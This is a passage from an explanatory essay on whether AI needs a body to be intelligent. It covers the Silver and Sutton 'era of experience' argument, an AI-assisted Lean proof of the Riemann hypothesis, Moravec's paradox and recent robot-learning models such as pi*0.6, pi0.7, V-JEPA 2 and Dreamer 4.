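In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the researchers behind the Atari robot, argue that agents must learn from their own experience. Like Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, they think AI trained on human data will struggle to get beyond what people already know.

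They expect future agents to learn over long periods instead of in short conversations, and to act on their surroundings as well as exchange text with people. Rewards would come from measurable results, such as a student's exam score, instead of a person's guess about which action is best. The agents' planning needn't resemble human reasoning. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* summarizes this as relying less on data from people and more on interaction with the world.

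None of this requires a physical body. *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025) connects Silver and Sutton's essay to AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated about 100 million more by interacting with Lean's proof checker, or about 1,000 for every human proof.

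In April 2026, Silver repeated that language models are fundamentally limited by their dependence on human data, according to *The Shape of the Ask*. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes this claim harder to defend, since Claude began with human text and helped prove something no human had proved. Silver could reply that Claude got that far because of reinforcement learning and checkable feedback, which the essay recommends. Researchers could test this by giving the same problem to a version of the model that had learned only from text.

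Claude also falls short of Sutton's ideal in that it doesn't learn continuously. After months on one problem, a language model has its notes and its proof, but its network is unchanged unless its developers train it further. Sutton and Khurram Javed, who also worked on the Atari robot, have founded Oak Lab to build agents that do learn continuously, as Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes.

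### How much one proof can show

The proof is a weak test of whether intelligence needs a body, because mathematics needs little contact with the world, which is why Turing put it on his list. Someone who thinks a machine needs a body to learn to pick up a cup can accept the proof without changing their mind. But the proof does count against the claim that no system without a body could be intelligent. A defender of that claim could answer that Alpöge has a body, but it is hard to see what his body contributed to the steps where Claude got ahead of him.

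The proof is even weaker evidence that an agent can do without a society. Torres notes that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Even the formal statement that Claude had to prove came from people. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they wrote it for Mathlib. The idea that language models borrow people's experience therefore applies here too, though Claude mostly borrowed theorems.

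Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which holds that AI "does not replace the collective human labor behind a result." The point also applies to human mathematicians, who build on earlier work too.

According to Quanta Magazine, the mathematician Tim Gowers said an earlier AI result used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans," but he still thought no human should get credit for the solution.

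The single-prompt results from OpenAI suggest that a model doesn't always need a human partner while it works, but they leave open whether it needs the mathematics it learned from people. A fair test, modelled on AlphaGo Zero, would start an agent with only Lean and a few axioms and measure how much number theory it rediscovered. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the agent would also have to decide which theorems are worth proving, because Lean checks only whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem is trivial or deep. So far, people have mostly made that decision.

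It is also unclear how far this kind of success extends beyond mathematics. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test," including improving AI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, considers this possible but also suggests models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

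Both could be right, because tests differ so much in speed and cost. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker went through the entire 17-million-line proof in under 28 minutes. But a couple can't repeat their wedding to find out which seating plan works best.

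## Robots and models trained on video

In September 2026, the robotics company Figure announced that its humanoid robots had completed 56% of their trials at making beds, folding towels and tidying living rooms in unfamiliar homes. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, notes that this is still far from dependable housework. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came two months after Figure's announcement. Most adults can make a bed and very few can do research in number theory, so AI seems to be learning these skills in the opposite order from people.

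The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests fairly easily, but that it was "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He argued that we sense and move superbly without noticing because these abilities evolved over a billion years. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and it feels hard because we aren't very good at it yet.

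The essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the paradox. AI researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as soccer, or the reverse, such as searching the web. They ignore tic-tac-toe, which is easy for both, and predicting stock prices, which is hard for both. Recognizing objects in pictures was a standard example of the paradox until neural networks suddenly got good at it around 2012. So the paradox is a poor guide to what machines will learn next, even if it describes the current gap between people and machines well.

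A simpler explanation is that robots lack data. Physical Intelligence, a company that makes AI models for robots, points out in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) that nobody posts instructions online for moving your arm while you scrub a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody could put it into words. This fits the finding that language models know less about movement than about the senses. If lack of data is the problem, robots should improve once they have enough of the right data, though it may not have to come from a robot's own body.

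### What would count as general intelligence

People who argue that AI needs a body often mean different things by "intelligence" and "body". In *A Call for Embodied AI*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) argue that embodiment is the necessary next step toward artificial general intelligence, by which they mean a system that can understand, learn and apply knowledge across a wide range of tasks as flexibly as people and animals do. They think language models fall short because they learn from data that engineers have collected for them, can't seek out valuable new information, and have no stake in whether their output is true. They expect that an agent that had to keep itself going in a changing world would learn to value the truth because it would suffer from its mistakes.

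The paper cites the kitten carousel experiment to show that learners need to act, but doesn't mention how much trouble other laboratories had repeating the result. Its point about continual learning is stronger, since the weights of most language models don't change while people use them.

But Paolo and colleagues count anything that perceives its environment, acts on it and learns from it as embodied, which amounts to situatedness plus continual learning. One of their examples is an intelligent router that directs traffic in a telecommunications network. They also consider the systems that recommend posts on social media closer to embodiment than language models are, because those systems learn from how users react. An agent that kept improving by writing proofs and having Lean check them would come close to meeting this definition, so the argument gives little support to the idea that AI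 needs arms and legs.

Other defenders of embodiment set a stricter standard, under which a general intelligence must match people at everything they do, including physical work. In a well-known test of this kind, proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. A system without a body fails by definition, even if it can prove theorems. But a system may not need a body to learn the skill. If a network trained only on video could make the coffee once someone installed it in a robot, it would have needed the body only to do the job.

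Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years and now runs AMI Labs, avoids the term "artificial general intelligence" because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialized. He prefers "advanced machine intelligence." But he does say that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, and his main argument is about quantities of data. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun estimates that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, which a person would need 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has taken in about as much by sight. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* gives his figure for the child's waking life as 16,000 hours, which implies:

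10¹⁴ bytes ÷ (16,000 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 1.7 million bytes per second

Counting bytes makes the comparison look more precise than it is. At that rate, a child who stares at a wall for an hour takes in about six billion bytes and learns almost nothing. LeCun says that touch serves the same purpose for blind children, but touch presumably supplies far less data than sight, and blind children still learn to reason and talk well. The amount of data therefore can't be the most important factor. LeCun is more persuasive about the content of the data, since video shows how things fall, slide and spill, which people rarely write down.

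LeCun argues for learning from the senses, which isn't quite the same as having a body. A baby in a stroller receives plenty of visual data without going anywhere by itself. He wants machines to learn world models from video, audio and other noisy data, and then to plan by predicting the result of each possible action. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS." Investors have given AMI Labs more than $1 billion to try his alternative.

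### How a robot learns to fold laundry

The most capable household robots combine several kinds of learning. An example is π∗0.6 (pronounced "pi star 0.6"), a model that Physical Intelligence released in November 2025. It starts as Gemma 3, a Google model with four billion weights that learned from text and images on the web. The network can recognize a cup and connect the word "espresso" with a coffee machine before it has controlled any robot.

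People then steer robots through many tasks by remote control while a computer records the camera images, the positions of the joints and the commands. As Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) explain in *π∗0.6*, the training data included tens of thousands of hours of such demonstrations on many kinds of robots. Training adjusts the network to make the person's commands more probable, by maximizing the average of

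ln π(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₕ | oₜ, ℓ)

Here oₜ is the readings from the robot's cameras and joints, ℓ is the instruction, and the a's are the next few commands. A language model learns the same way, but with words instead of movements.

The arms need 50 commands a second, and choosing each one as if it were a word would take too long. Physical Intelligence therefore attaches a smaller network, called an action expert, that produces a whole run of commands at once. During training, a program blends each correct command a with a random number ω:

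x = τa + (1 − τ)ω

The blend depends on τ, which is between 0 and 1. The action expert receives x and learns to predict ω − a, the direction from the correct command to the random number. To control the robot, it starts from random numbers and moves in the opposite direction in small steps. If the correct angle for a joint is 40 degrees and the random starting point is 10, the network should predict 10 − 40 = −30. Moving a tenth of that distance in the opposite direction adds 3 degrees, so ten steps take the angle from 10 to 40. Before the action expert starts, the larger network puts the next part of the job into words, such as "pick up the coffee cup," to guide it.

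So far the robot has only imitated people. In the last stage it practices. It attempts the task, and a person records whether it succeeded and sometimes takes over by remote control to fix a mistake. Every step costs the robot one point and a failure costs many more, so the best result is to finish quickly. Another network learns to estimate the points still to come, V, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. The advantage of a stretch of n steps is:

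A = (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ)

Suppose the network predicts 100 more steps when the robot reaches for a sleeve, and 80 more after the robot has taken ten steps. The advantage is then A = −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, because the robot did 20 steps' worth of work in ten. If the robot had fumbled the sleeve and the network then predicted 95 more steps, A would be −10 − 95 + 100 = −5. The training program labels movements "positive" if their advantage is above some threshold and "negative" otherwise, and trains the model on all of them with their labels. After training, the robot always receives the "positive" label, which makes it produce the sort of movement that worked.

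Practice more than doubled the robot's successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved its failures, compared with a model that had only seen demonstrations of the same tasks. In a stricter test, where a T-shirt had to end up with its collar facing up, the robot succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts, without any human corrections. It also made espresso for 13 hours straight.

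The learning algorithm mattered too. When Amin and colleagues used a pair of more conventional methods on the same practice data, they got little or no improvement over learning from demonstrations. The robot also depended on people much more than a toddler learning to walk does. People judged its attempts and reset the scene after each one.

### New homes and new bodies

A robot that can fold a shirt in the laboratory may still fail in an unfamiliar bedroom. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier model in three homes that were not in its training data. They had about 400 hours of data from wheeled robots doing chores in around 100 homes, but this made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from other kinds of robots and from the web. In the new homes, the robots could usually put dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket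 and items in a drawer, but the scoring gave partial credit, so moving half the dishes earned about 50%.

The researchers trained versions of the model on data from 3 to 104 locations to find out how much the variety of homes mattered, then tested them in mock kitchens and bedrooms. Performance generally improved with more locations, and with 104 the model did about as well as one trained on data from the test rooms. Every version saw the same number of examples, so the gain must have come from variety. Oh and colleagues' learning rule also improved with more varied environments, but it had more experience as well, so its gain may not have come from variety alone.

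Removing the other robots' data from training made π0.5 significantly worse, even though those robots had different bodies and many couldn't move around. Removing the web data made no clear difference to how well the robot did the chores, but it made the robot significantly worse at picking out kinds of objects it had never handled.

Physical Intelligence's next major model, π0.7, transferred skills between bodies even better. It folded T-shirts with two heavy industrial arms, although all the laundry data came from a much smaller robot that has to move differently (*π0.7*, 2026). Its success rate matched that of human operators who had an average of 375 hours of experience with remote control but were using the heavy arms for the first time.

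The Atari robot's policies, by contrast, transferred poorly even to a second robot of the same design. This is probably because each policy had trained on only one body, while π0.7 had learned from many. Yudkowsky suggested in 2017 that an AI could learn to use new bodies quickly by practicing with many random ones, and these results support that idea, at least for robot arms. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, Physical Intelligence considers the training method more important than the design of the network.

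π0.7 can also learn from being told what to do. When someone asked it to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made a few false starts and got only part of the way. With a person talking it through each step, it did much better. The company then trained the part of the system that plans subtasks on these instructions, and the robot could manage without a coach. The researchers searched the training data and found only two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some material from a public dataset. This is closer to how a parent teaches a child than anything in the Atari experiments. The coaching worked because the robot could already carry out instructions like "open the drawer," so a society's help depended on earlier physical training.

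### Learning from video

Physical Intelligence's robots learned from an enormous amount of data recorded while people controlled robots remotely, which is slow and expensive to collect. Video is much cheaper. If it can replace robot data, a learner may be able to learn most of what it would otherwise need a body to learn by watching others.

Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta, LeCun's laboratory at the time, tested this in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They first trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video, hiding parts of each clip so that it learned to predict them. The model predicted a summary of each missing part, as a list of numbers, rather than every pixel. The summary can leave out unpredictable details, such as exactly how leaves flutter, and keep information about where things are and how they move.

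A model trained this way can't control a robot, because it has no idea what any command does. The researchers therefore trained a second network on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. It learned to predict how the summary of a scene would change after each movement. To move a cup, the system compares the predicted result of many possible movements with a photograph of the goal:

cost = | P(z, a₁, …, aₖ) − E(g) |

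Here z is the summary of the current scene, P predicts the summary after movements a₁ to aₖ, and E(g) is the summary of the goal photograph g. The system looks for the movements with the lowest cost, makes the first one, then plans again.

It could pick up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere in 65% to 80% of trials, in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. But it took about 16 seconds to plan each movement. The researchers also had to provide photographs of intermediate stages, such as the gripper holding the cup, and position the camera carefully. The experiment is impressive for how little robot data it used, but moving a cup across a table is much easier than making a bed.

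Like Held's kittens in the box, V-JEPA 2 learned nearly all it knew about how things move by watching. It then needed some experience of acting to connect that knowledge to commands, and even that experience was secondhand, because people had steered the robot arms.

For more complicated work, robot data seems to make video useful. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues gave robot models video of people doing tasks the robots had never done. The video helped only if the model had already trained on a large and varied enough set of robot data. Without that training, the model apparently couldn't relate a human hand to the robot's gripper.

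Once a model can do this, recordings of people may be very valuable. Salvador reports that Figure's model had a 56% success rate in unfamiliar homes with the company's dataset of human behavior, and 9% without it. For simpler skills, human video alone may be enough. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes robots that learned to navigate cluttered rooms using only video that people had filmed from their own point of view. Figure sells robots, so these results would be more convincing if someone else repeated them.

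### Learning in simulated and generated worlds

A robot can also practice in a simulator. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a small network that keeps a humanoid balanced and coordinates its limbs. The network trained entirely in simulation, in over 200,000 environments running at once, and learned to copy more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement. The environments' physical properties varied at random, so the network couldn't rely on the particulars of any one environment. It then worked on real robots without further training.

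This is a much better result than the Klask robot got from random variation alone. A robot's own weight and joints are probably easier to simulate than a soapy sponge or a crumpled shirt, which may be why only the balance part of Figure's system learned entirely in simulation. The network practiced with only a simulated body, but its training still included recordings of human movement.

A model can also learn the simulator itself from recordings. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap describe Dreamer 4, a successor to the Atari agent DreamerV3. It learned a world model of the video game Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practiced by reinforcement learning inside the model's predictions. Finding a diamond can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent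 to do it without practicing in the game. It found a diamond in only 0.7% of its attempts.

Dreamer 4 learned a good model of the game even when only about 100 hours of the video included a record of the player's key presses. Like V-JEPA 2, it gained most of its knowledge from watching and needed only a small amount of data about actions to use it.

Unlike a simulator written by engineers, a learned world model could learn an effect that no engineer had expected, such as the wear on the Atari robot's joystick, provided the effect was visible in the recordings. For now, robots use such models mostly to help them plan. π0.7, for example, can receive a generated picture of how the scene should look at the end of the next step.

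Physical skill therefore doesn't always require the learner's own physical practice. A robot can learn balance in simulation and much of what it needs to know about objects from video. But the robots that do real chores have all relied on physical data from some source. When Physical Intelligence tried to teach a set of household tasks to a vision-language model with no earlier robot training, it failed at all of them. The company's robot model, given the same lessons, had an average success rate of 52%. A robot's own practice seems to add speed and reliability.

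### Does physical training improve other kinds of reasoning?

If bodies are important for intelligence in general, a model that learns to handle objects should also get better at something else, such as mathematics or giving advice. There is very little evidence that this happens, and researchers have rarely measured it. Knowledge clearly does transfer from the web to robots, since web data helped π0.5 with unfamiliar objects.

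In 2023, Danny Driess and colleagues described Google's PaLM-E, for which they trained language models on a mixture of images, text and robot data. On ordinary language tasks, the smallest model lost about 87% of its original performance at generating language, while the largest lost about 4%. We can't attribute the loss to the robot data, because most of the mixture had nothing to do with robots. But nothing suggests that the robot data made the models better at using language.

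Engineers also design robot models as if physical training could erase what the models already know. In π∗0.6, they stop the action expert's corrections from reaching the rest of the network. Black and colleagues kept web data in the last phase of π0.5's training to preserve its grasp of language and images. Robot data might still help, since a model that has to learn thousands of joint angles may need protection from forgetting even if some of what it learns is useful elsewhere.

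V-JEPA 2 comes closest to a positive result. When Assran and colleagues connected it to a language model, the combination answered questions about video very well for its size. But those questions are about the physical world, so the result only weakly supports the idea that watching or handling objects improves abstract thought. A proper test would give two copies of a language model the same amount of extra training, one on robot data and the other on more text, and compare them on subjects unrelated to robots. If the copy trained on robot data did better, that would be some of the best evidence yet for the practical claim about bodies. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis without controlling a robot, so any benefit that physical training has for mathematics can't be essential.

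### Household robots in late 2026

At the end of 2025, robots could give impressive demonstrations but were still far worse at ordinary chores. Speakers at a conference covered by Fortune (2025) warned that many robots able to do a backflip struggled to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water.

Some chores turned out to be easier for robots than experts expected. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a set of "Olympic" events for robots, including washing a greasy pan, using a key, turning a sock inside out and making a peanut butter sandwich. Within about three months, robots from the company Physical Intelligence had done most of the events they tried, usually with less than nine hours of new data for each. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had chosen tasks he thought would require a sense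 of touch, but later learned that the company's robots can't sense force.

These robots could spread peanut butter by sight, whereas people rely on touch for almost everything they do with their hands. This counts against the idea that a robot needs a body much like ours. The evidence is weak, though, because the robots failed nearly half the time, and a person with numb fingers can also learn to compensate by looking.

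Figure's trials had a success rate of 56%. A robot with that chance of finishing each of three daily chores would finish all three on only 0.56³ ≈ 18% of days, if the chances were independent. Robots still generally perform poorly in new situations. At a conference in August, Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, called this the biggest bottleneck for embodied AI, as the Shanghai newspaper Wen Hui Bao (2026) reported.

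Companies have started to sell robot housecleaning anyway. In *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, Frandino (2026) reports on a San Francisco company that hopes to clean people's homes with humanoid robots. Experts interviewed for CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* expect wider use to take years. Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures on the trade site HumanoidMegaHub, but theme parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth.

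Holson has since set harder events in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. One is to take the trash out through a door, down some steps and to the curb, and another is to get into a car and buckle the seat belt. In a third, the robot has to help a person carry a coffee table into a living room. The person walks forward, so the robot has to walk backward and open the door while holding up its end.
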